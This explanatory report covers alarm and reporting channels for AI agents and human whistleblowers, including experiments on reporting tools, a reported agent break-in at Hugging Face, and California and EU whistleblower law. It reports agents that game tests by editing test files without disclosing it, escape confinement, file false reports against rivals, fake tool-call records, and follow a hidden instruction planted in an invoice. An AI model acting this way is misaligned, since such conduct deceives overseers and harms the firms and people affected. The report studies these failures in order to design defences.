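The policy reduced hacking more than the tool did. After allowing for differences between models and problems, Gomez estimates that the tool cut the odds of hacking by a factor of 2.14, the policy by 4.10, and the combination by 9.18. Since 2.14 × 4.10 is 8.8, the combined effect is about what one would expect if the two measures worked independently. However, the policy made agents use the tool more often, so a firm that wants reports as well as good behaviour has a reason to write such a policy.

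Agents that could report solved about as many problems as agents that could not, although the experiment was too small to detect a change of less than about ten percentage points. Giving agents both the policy and a way to report did not measurably raise the cost of a run. The policy alone raised it by about 14 per cent, perhaps because it told agents to stop at a conflict without giving them a way to report it.

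Of the 154 reports, all but one named the real defect. Gomez compared them with monitoring, in which another model read each agent's reasoning and code comments. When monitoring picked up a complaint about the tests, the complaint named the real defect 86 per cent of the time. Across the 720 runs in which agents had the tool, monitoring alone found the defect in 275 (38.2 per cent), and monitoring and reports together found it in 348 (48.3 per cent). The channel is therefore worth having even where a firm already monitors its agents.

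More than half of those runs still produced no correct warning by either route. One of the nine defects showed up only in tests that the agents could not see, which explains some of the missing warnings but not most of them. In its reasoning, Claude Fable 5 identified the defect in 176 of 225 runs across all conditions, but it filed reports in only 13 of the 90 runs where it had the tool. An absence of reports is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. One way to check whether agents still report problems is to occasionally give them a task with a planted defect.

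### The models that resisted

With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped hacking altogether. The other two were Google's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking rate fell from 55.6 per cent of runs to 24.4, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 24.4 to 17.8. But Flash hacked more often when each measure was used alone, at 28.9 per cent with the tool, 31.1 with the policy and 48.9 with the brief instruction. Each figure comes from only 45 runs, so the smaller changes may be chance, but the rise to 48.9 is less likely to be. A firm should test each model it uses, because an average over eight models can hide one that reacts badly.

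With both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in more than half its runs, more than any other model, while Gemini 3.5 Flash filed none. A model that reports often may still behave badly in the runs where it doesn't file a report.

Some of the hacking was less dishonest than the word suggests. Across the four main conditions, agents edited test files in 95 runs, and in 70 of those the program they handed in was correct. In those 70 runs they had in effect repaired a broken test, though the answer mentioned the edit in only three of the 95. Without the 70 runs, the hacking rates are 15.3 per cent with no measures, 10.6 with the tool, 4.7 with the policy and 3.6 with both. The conditions rank in the same order, but adding the tool to the policy now makes a difference of only four runs in 360. Which count matters depends on the work. In a payroll bureau, an agent quietly rewriting the check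 on outgoing payments is serious even if every payment that day was right.

### How far to trust the result

The prompts mentioned the tool and also told agents that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the effect may come from that recommendation. The wording also changed between conditions. The prompts told agents with only the policy that they should not complete a task that conflicted with it, but told agents with both measures that they must escalate. Gomez acknowledges both problems and suggests a trial with a neutral description of the tool. This matters less for a firm than for explaining why channels work, since the firm can copy the recommendation along with the tool.

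The 99 per cent accuracy figure comes from an experiment in which every problem agents could report on had a real defect. Gomez also ran nine sound problems, but with no measures in place, so the results do not show how often agents would report a fault that did not exist. Most tasks in ordinary work are sound, so the share of true reports will be lower than 99 per cent. False reports will also limit how many true ones a person can read.

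The experiment also used only nine problems, all from one benchmark. Without any measures, the rate of hacking ranged from 2.5 per cent on one problem to 77.5 per cent on another. Because runs on the same problem resemble each other, 360 runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. Even in Gomez's most cautious analysis, the combination cut the odds of hacking by a factor of 5.6, with a plausible range from 2 to 15. That is good evidence of a real effect on problems of this kind. In an earlier experiment of Gomez's, a channel cut harmful acts in a blackmail scenario from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent, which suggests that the effect extends beyond programming.

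Gomez also argues that reporting takes the place of hacking, because 152 of the 154 reports came from runs without any hacking. With both measures in place, no run contained both a report and a hack. But six models never hacked in that condition and Gemini 3.5 Flash never reported, so none of those seven could have done both. Only the results from Gemini 3.1 Pro can test the claim. It reported in 24 runs and hacked in 11, never in the same run. That would be very unlikely by chance, but the model may have reported on some problems and hacked on others.

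Each agent worked alone, with no other agents to compete with it or urge it on. The agents at OpenAI worked alongside hundreds of others that treated the attack as normal, and no experiment has yet shown whether a reporting tool would work under that influence.

OpenAI is addressing the problem through training, by extending its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An earlier OpenAI method, "confessions", trains a model to disclose its own misbehaviour through a dedicated channel. Gomez notes that a confession describes what the model has already done, whereas an escalation report can describe a problem with the task before the model acts. If a bank cannot reverse a wrong payment, only the earlier report helps. Firms that rent their models can rarely retrain them, but they can add a reporting tool and a policy in an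 afternoon.

### Reports to people outside the firm

If the bureau's owners are the thieves, an alarm has to go to someone else. Whether an agent should send it there depends partly on the rules its developer trained it to follow.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It allows a model to object in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authority or refuse to take part. A model may also use a designated channel opened by someone with the authority to do so, and should report rogue behaviour by itself or other AI systems to those it works for, even if they have not asked. Anthropic accepts that unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders could be right in principle in extreme cases, but for now it wants Claude to rule it out. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes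 could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, contained a similar ban for a different reason. Under its 2025 text, a model should pursue only the goals its instructions give it, and should not take up law enforcement, such as whistleblowing, on its own initiative. Anthropic treats the ban as a response to present conditions, whereas in OpenAI's text it followed from the general rule that a model has no agenda of its own.

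Under either approach, whether an agent may report depends on authorisation. A firm that installs a reporting tool should state in the agent's instructions who has approved it and what it covers. Otherwise a cautious model may conclude that it isn't allowed to bypass the team leader who gave it the task and message the owners directly.

Some people also want agents to be able to report outside the firm. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported in September that two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, is behind one such service, the AI Contact Hotline.

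That incident is the best argument for such services. Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and declined to join it, but they left without telling anyone who could stop it. One wrote that it could not report externally what it had seen. Agents can use an outside line when their operator never built a channel, and it may be their only option when the operator is the wrongdoer.

But the OpenAI agents were not supposed to have internet access. An agent without access could reach an outside hotline only by breaking out of its confinement, which is the kind of act the hotline is meant to catch. A payroll agent that could reach one might send strangers the salaries of a client's staff. It might also mistake a fraud drill for a fraud, because it sees only a small part of the firm's business and cannot ask others about what it sees. The people who answer the hotline cannot halt the bureau's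 payments. They can only tell the firm or try to persuade a regulator to act, so a hotline lacks the recipient with final authority that an algedonic channel requires.

These objections are strong enough that a firm should not leave the decision to its agents. It can still prepare for dishonest owners by agreeing in advance on an outside recipient, such as its auditor, and a short list of matters that agents may report. The agent could send a bare alarm with no client data, and the auditor would use its existing rights of access to investigate. Dishonest owners would probably refuse to set this up, though.

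### When agents file false reports

Unlike Gomez's agents, those that Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* could gain by lying. In three simulations, agents competed for attention on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or shared a lake of fish. Half of the agents had been trained on good advice and secure code, and the other half on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the report removed that agent immediately, without being checked.

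In the social media and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against rivals, though nobody had trained or told them to, and the scheme removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as offenders. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate. A fisher that takes too much leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the actual offender, whereas a chatbot gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not.

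Before installing a channel, a firm can ask what an agent would gain from a false report. The payroll bureau's agents have little reason to accuse each other while they work on separate clients. If the operations manager starts giving more work to the agents with the best scores, and a report suspends the accused agent, the bureau has recreated the conditions of the chatbot simulation.

An agent may also support a report with false evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained faked tool calls, where the record did not match what the agent had done. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automatic grader, not a person. But an agent with this ability can also alter the record it attaches to a report.

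Outsiders can also plant reports. A fraudster might hide a line in an invoice telling any AI system that reads it to report a competitor's bank account as stolen. The agent that passes this on may be working as intended. Agents at OpenAI were similarly easy to sway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it "GO".

### Checking a report without blocking it

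Ye and Steinhardt's simplest remedy was to have a small AI model check each report before removing anyone. This did better than unchecked removal in all twelve combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. They then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. That worked very well against agents explicitly ordered to abuse the system, but in one of the other settings it gave the worst result of the study, worse than removing agents at random, because both honest agents and the checker sometimes made mistakes. A firm that penalises every mistaken report can expect to lose honest reporters in the same way.

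Their most consistent method kept a score of each reporter's reliability. A basic version of the score is:

reliability = (2 + true reports) ÷ (3 + true reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. The checker examines an accused agent once the scores of those reporting it add up to 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to prompt a check. But an agent can mix false reports with true ones and keep much of its score. After ten of each, it still has 12/23, or 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent scores 12/178, or 0.07, and its reports have almost no effect. This version came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings, and in eight of them it needed less checking than examining every report.

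An alarm channel should adopt only part of the method. In the simulations, ignoring a report usually did little harm because other agents would report the same offender later. In a payroll bureau, an agent with a poor record may be the only witness to a theft, and the owners might not learn of it if a low score blocked the agent's report. It is safer to use the score to decide which reports to check first. The score should also be attached to the model and its instructions rather than to the individual agent, because if the bureau starts a fresh agent for every job, each one arrives with a clean record.

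Authentication establishes who sent a report. The agents at OpenAI found they needed it when one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 then adopted digital signatures, but Wijk and colleagues found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The bureau can avoid both problems if the software that runs the agents labels each report with its sender and rejects any label an agent supplies. This is easy inside one firm, but harder when agents from several firms work together, because the firms must agree on who issues identities and who can withdraw them. A verified sender can still be mistaken, or be manipulated by text it has read, such as the fraudster's invoice.

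To trace the accusation to the invoice, the recipient needs provenance, a record of where the claim came from. The bureau's software can list every document an agent opened before it reported and store the list where the agent cannot change it. An investigator who saw that the accusation appeared word for word in an incoming invoice would know that the agent had taken it from there. But this creates a store of payslips and bank details that the bureau must protect and somebody must read.

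Only an independent check can settle whether the report is true. A payment can be confirmed with the bank in minutes, but checking a long piece of work by many agents can be very expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in their six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A firm that uses a model to check an agent's reports should at least choose a different model from the one the agent runs on, and have a person look at the original records in a sample of cases.

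All of these checks take time, so the report should reach the recipient immediately, marked as unchecked, while the checks continue. If the bureau wants an automatic response in the meantime, it should choose one that is easy to undo, such as slowing the accused agent down. A false report then slows the bureau's work for an hour, and a rival agent gains very little by making one.

The automatic identity label does not harm an AI agent, which has no career to lose. If the bureau also labels its clerks' reports, some clerks will not report for fear of damaging their careers.

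## Protecting the people who raise an alarm

Someone who reports a dangerous fault usually takes the risk alone, while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose an engineer at the payroll bureau finds that an update makes the tax agents hide unexplained sums in the suspense account, and the operations manager who approved the update wants to keep it. If the engineer tells the owners and they act, the clients avoid filing false tax returns, but the engineer may lose their job if the manager works out who reported the problem.

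### What the engineer has to weigh

For the engineer, reporting is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the owners listen and act, *B* is what preventing the harm is worth to the engineer, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is what retaliation would cost. Say the engineer would give up $30,000 to prevent the false returns, sees a 30 per cent chance of being heard and a 20 per cent chance of being fired, and would lose $80,000 by it. The expected benefit is $9,000 and the expected cost $16,000, so the engineer keeps quiet. Each kind of protection changes a different term:

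| Protection | What changes | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $9,000 | $16,000 |
| Anonymity | *q* falls from 20% to 5% | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| A law that recovers half the loss | *C* falls from $80,000 to $40,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| A recipient who has to investigate | *p* rises from 30% to 60% | $18,000 | $16,000 |

Any one of these would be enough here, but they can also work against each other. If the owners cannot question an anonymous reporter, they may give up on the report. If that cuts *p* to 10 per cent, the benefit drops to $3,000 and the engineer is silent again, even with *q* at 5 per cent.

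None of the protections changes *B*. The false returns might cost clients a million dollars, but the engineer's decision depends only on how much the engineer cares about that loss.

*C* can be very large at the companies that build the most advanced models, because much of the pay there comes as shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given Kokotajlo little help.

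### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked for an anonymous route to company boards, regulators and an independent body. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

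Like an automatic trigger, a law of this kind covers only what somebody foresaw. Legislators have to recognise a danger and ban it before anyone can safely report it, and AI systems acquire abilities faster than legislatures pass bills. For example, an engineer who had realised in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment might not hold its agents could have described the danger exactly and still been unable to name a law that the weakness broke. Once the agents had broken into Hugging Face, there may well have been a crime to report, but the warning would have come too late. Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected such a warning.

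The alternative is to protect reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. American federal employees have had this protection for decades when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting. New York gives private employees similar protection, but most other states do not.

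### What California's law protects

*California SB 53* (2025) partly protects people who raise an alarm. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the Act's safety rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that arises from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the employee must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

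The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A model must contribute to the incident in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
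- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how high the threshold for protection is. Agents attacked another company without human oversight and outside their developer's control, so the kind of incident fits, but it caused neither 50 casualties nor a billion dollars of damage. An employee who had predicted exactly what happened would have qualified only if they also had reasonable cause to believe that the agents might do something far worse.

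A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include model thefts that cause harm, losses of control that injure someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, finds the definition of a covered employee unclear. It could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes. The courts may have to settle the question, but an engineer has to decide whether to report before they do.

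California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, since it covers anyone who reports a breach of law by their employer to the authorities or to a superior. SB 53 adds to the breaches they can report by requiring large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about such risks. A junior programmer who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report that as a violation without estimating casualties. Employees have less to report if the framework is vague or promises little.

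Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused. In the engineer's choice, anonymity lowers *q*, and the updates and the board's involvement should raise *p*. But a report that reached the directors only at the quarterly deadline would come too late to prevent harm from a fault that does its damage in an afternoon.

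An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case goes on, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

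All this leaves out most organisations that use AI agents. The payroll bureau rents its models rather than training them, so SB 53 does not protect its engineer. If the bureau were in California, the engineer could rely on the general law to report the false returns, because filing them is illegal. A reckless update that had not yet produced a false return would be harder to report under that law.

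### Objections to the law's narrowness

Early drafts of the bill covered contractors as well as employees. A summary of the amendments by the California Legislature lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections". LawAI considers this a serious gap, because AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that legislators had rewritten dozens of lines of the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said soon after it passed that he could not recall the details.

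Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He told the reporters that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly, and that companies had a real interest in their trade secrets. The argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected leaks to the press, but it protects reports to superiors, colleagues with authority to investigate, and public authorities, who are less likely than a newspaper to publish a trade secret.

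Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far. San Francisco Public Press states that an employee gets no protection until harm has occurred, except when predicting a catastrophe, and its comparison with the aviation, motor and rail industries marks SB 53 as giving none beforehand. But the requirement of actual injury appears mainly in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who is covered. A covered employee may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which exists before any harm occurs. One critic said the employee would need a "crystal ball", but reasonable cause to believe in the danger is enough, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

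The threshold is harder to defend. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls it arbitrary and expects companies to litigate every term in it. An engineer can often tell that a system is dangerous but not whether it would hurt 30 people or 60. LawAI adds that New York's law covers significant harm to a single person, and that California's single-incident rule could exclude a model that caused hundreds of separate deaths over a year. The California law also excludes attacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large, unless they involve one of the listed weapons.

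The penalties are weak too. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit would cost the company more. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensation, while LawAI expects the usual remedies of California's Labor Code to apply. Until a court decides which remedies apply, an engineer cannot say exactly how much the law reduces *C*.

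Even the anonymous channel leaves some employees unprotected. An employee may use it in good faith, but the Act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief, which is a stricter test. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the Act. LawAI points out that nothing in the Act explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the reporter.

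SB 53 does not explicitly protect public statements. On 5 October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). If a California employee warned a city council of a catastrophic risk, the council would not be on the Act's list of recipients.

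Finally, the engineer needs a recipient who can act. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Companies must separately report critical incidents to the state, but only after they happen. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of covered employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone uses this route.

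### The European channel and the proposals in Congress

The EU set up its reporting channel inside the regulator. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* went online in November 2025. It accepts reports that the AI Act has been violated by providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the Commission's AI Office oversees. People can report anonymously, upload documents in any EU language, and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions and track the report. The inbox addresses the main weakness of anonymous reporting by letting investigators question someone they cannot identify.

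The tool is also open to more people than California's route. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible users. Anyone without a professional link to a provider has to use the Commission's general complaints form, which requires a name and contact details.

The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act offered secrecy, but for its first eight months it came with no specific legal protection against retaliation. That protection, under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, applied only from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The Directive also covers family members, which matters in an industry where couples often work for neighbouring companies. But an engineer employed in San Francisco would probably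 find European law hard to enforce against an American employer.

The European tool is still limited to reports of violations, but the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can itself be a violation. As with California's safety frameworks, whether people are protected when they report a danger depends on whether the general duty to manage risk covers it.

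In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring a violation or a minimum number of casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, covering contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues report that the proposals broadly share a reasonable-belief standard, protect both internal and external reports, and bar contracts that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration. They were still proposals when that report was written in August.

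Three newer federal bills focus on testing models and letting the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) points out that none of them would override stronger state laws.

### What companies promise their staff

A firm can offer more protection than the law requires. OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law and company policies. Its list of misconduct includes retaliation and "intentional violations of OpenAI policies" on the safe development, testing or use of AI. The policy also invites reports of misconduct that it does not list, and tells staff who are unsure whether something qualifies to report it anyway. Without these provisions, the focus on intentional violations would repeat the problem with laws about illegality,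 since an honest mistake that breaks no policy can be just as dangerous.

OpenAI gives different instructions to members of its "extended workforce", who work there but have another employer. It tells them to report to that employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's own employees. Any other report therefore passes through a company that has an interest in keeping its contract with OpenAI.

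The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had criticised how much OpenAI's legal team was involved. A company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, so someone with a concern may hesitate to confide in them. In its preliminary review of the new policy, AIWI welcomed the compliance team's larger role and a separate path for AI safety concerns, but it could not tell whether the experts on that path would be internal or external.

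In September, OpenAI also promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned model behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history of a disused German wiki and found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. An employee who flags such behaviour needs to know who controls the investigation and who decides whether to disclose the result. If the company controls both, it can investigate properly and still keep the result to itself. A framework would protect against a repeat only if somebody other than the managers responsible for the model could require disclosure.

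### The dismissals of 2026

What happens to colleagues who speak up matters more to staff than written policies do, and in 2026 OpenAI's staff had two such cases to judge by.

In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had committed sex discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues report both accounts and observe that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. California's rule on proof exists for such cases, but it applies only after a protected report. Harm to children from a chatbot does not resemble any of SB 53's three kinds of catastrophe, so she would have had to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

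The second case began on 1 October, when OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said that they had broken company protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers then wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had shared, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

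Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI computing error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. All three feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

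Critics saw OpenAI as punishing the openness it had just endorsed. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days earlier that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and Scorah have a professional stake in the subject: Koch runs AIWI, and Scorah runs Psst, a non-profit that helps people in technology companies disclose information safely. Their experience makes them worth listening to, but much of the published criticism comes from a small group, and Koch also co-wrote the article on Congress.

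The public evidence doesn't show who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach, perhaps for legitimate reasons, and outsiders cannot check the researchers' accounts of their own conduct. At least for Korbak and Balesni, the two sides seem to agree that the issue was communication with outsiders, but to disagree about whether it was within the researchers' duties. A firm can prevent that dispute by writing down, before an outside investigation begins, what its staff may tell the investigator and who can change those limits.

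SB 53 would probably not have helped the researchers. METR is neither a public authority nor a superior, and by their own account they were doing their jobs, not reporting a danger. But a colleague deciding whether to report something may pay little attention to these distinctions. If the dismissals raised that colleague's estimate of *q* from 20 to 40 per cent, they doubled the expected harm from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them.

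### Reports that a person can deny

Anonymity gives little protection when few people could have written the report. If only two people at the payroll bureau have seen the tax agents' suspense account, leaving the name off a report about it does very little to hide who wrote it. The operations manager might also punish both of them.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a manager who may be misbehaving threatens to retaliate against an employee if the authorities step in. The more the authorities' action depends on the employee's report, the more the manager can infer from it about who reported, and the better the threat works. An authority that acts on every complaint, and only on complaints, may therefore receive none. To keep receiving complaints, it has to act sometimes without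 one and sometimes fail to act on one.

Suppose the bureau's owners audit the tax team in 10 per cent of the months without a complaint and in 40 per cent of the months with one. If complaints arrive in one month out of twenty, only about 17 per cent of audits follow a complaint, so the manager can infer little from an audit about whether someone complained. The drawback is that the owners ignore 60 per cent of complaints in the month they arrive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest starting with weak enforcement until people begin to complain, then strengthening it without making each intervention more revealing.

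The same idea works for surveys. Ask every employee whether they have seen a dangerous fault that managers are ignoring, and let the software record 20 per cent of the "no" answers, chosen at random, as "yes". If *t* is the true share of "yes" answers, the recorded share is:

recorded share = *t* + 0.2 × (1 − *t*)

so that

*t* = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

A recorded share of 28 per cent implies a true rate of 10 per cent. Out of 100 people, 10 said "yes", and the software changed 18 of the other 90 answers to "yes".

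Nobody can prove from the record that a particular person complained, because anyone with a "yes" beside their name can truthfully say that the software may have put it there. Complainants are still not perfectly safe. In this example 10 of the 28 recorded complaints are real, so a "yes" raises the chance that the person complained from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. A manager willing to punish on suspicion could still do so, but would punish nearly two innocent people for every real complainant, which is difficult to pass off as ordinary discipline. The protection also holds if someone steals the file or a court demands it, because the record never contained the original answers.

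Laura Boudreau, Chassang and two colleagues tried the method on a harder subject in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They surveyed workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh by telephone. Interviewers asked some workers, chosen at random, directly about harassment by their managers, and told others that the system would automatically record some answers as complaints. The experiment also tested whether it helped to build rapport first or to not record the worker's team.

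With direct questions, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 per cent sexual harassment and 9.9 per cent threatening behaviour. After correction for the false complaints, the deniable version gave rates of about 6, 7 and 14 per cent, almost quadrupling the first two. Building rapport and removing team names made no significant difference. This suggests that firms may not get many more reports by leaving names off forms, since workers spoke up when the record could not be used as proof against them.

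The increase in reports probably means that direct questions had been missing most of the harassment, since workers risked so much by answering them. But the researchers could not check the individual reports, so some of the increase may have come from workers who felt freer to make false accusations. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI engineers, who have more savings and better prospects than garment workers but may also have shares to lose.

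### Beer's satisfaction meters

Beer had planned a pooled signal for Chile decades earlier. Citizens would have a meter with a dial, which they could turn towards satisfaction or dissatisfaction at any time, such as during a minister's speech on television. The system would add up a whole community's readings electrically and show the total to both politicians and citizens. Citizens would not be answering set questions, so the government could not limit what they expressed discontent about, and they would not have to give a reason. Beer's son Simon built prototypes, but the meters never went into regular use.

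Unlike the deniable survey, the meters hide a person's reading only if nobody taps the wire before the readings are added together. A government could have tapped it to find out which households disliked a speech, whereas the survey's software would have made individual answers unreliable before anyone could read them. However, a meter reading can change by the minute, while a survey produces a result only when somebody decides to run one.

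Neither method can pick out one urgent fault. If the payroll bureau put a meter on all thirty desks, the engineer who had found the bad update could move the average by a thirtieth at most, about as much as a colleague with a trivial complaint. The deniable survey works no better in a firm this small. Even if nobody had a complaint, the software would record eight or more of the thirty answers as "yes" in about one survey in four, and eight is roughly the number to expect if three people had real complaints. Averaging many surveys would reduce the noise, but the false returns would have gone out long before then.

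An urgent report therefore has to be a single message with enough detail for somebody to find the fault, and that detail may reveal who wrote it. When sending such a report, the engineer still depends on an anonymous two-way inbox, the law, and how the owners treated the last person who spoke up. The pooled survey can help by measuring whether staff trust that direct line. In a company with a few thousand employees, a question with deniable answers, such as "Have you held back a safety report in the past three months?", would give a usable estimate of how many alarms the owners are not getting.

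## Keeping alarms few enough to be believed

Alarms help the owners only if someone sends them and the owners still read them. Bare signals take up little of a recipient's attention only while they are rare, and a monitor that looks very accurate can still send a thousand false alarms a day.

### Why an accurate monitor sends mostly false alarms

How much a recipient should believe an alarm depends on three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that set it off.

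Out of *N* cases, *Np* are dangerous, and the monitor flags *sNp* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are harmless, and it flags *fN*(1 − *p*) of those. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, so it equals the true alarms divided by all alarms. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

positive predictive value = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the payroll bureau belongs to a franchise whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day, a run being one agent's attempt at one task. Two of those runs are dangerous, so *p* is 0.00002. The franchise's monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it sends:

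true alarms = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,998 ≈ 1,000

The positive predictive value is 0.18 per cent, or one true alarm in about 557. Better detection would hardly change this, because the false-alarm rate is 500 times the base rate. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous run, only one alarm in 501 would be true. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about equal to the base rate.

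The same arithmetic applies to reports by agents, such as those in Gomez's experiment. If only one task in a thousand had a defect and agents reported even a small share of the sound tasks, most of their reports would be false.

### What a limit of five alarms a day costs

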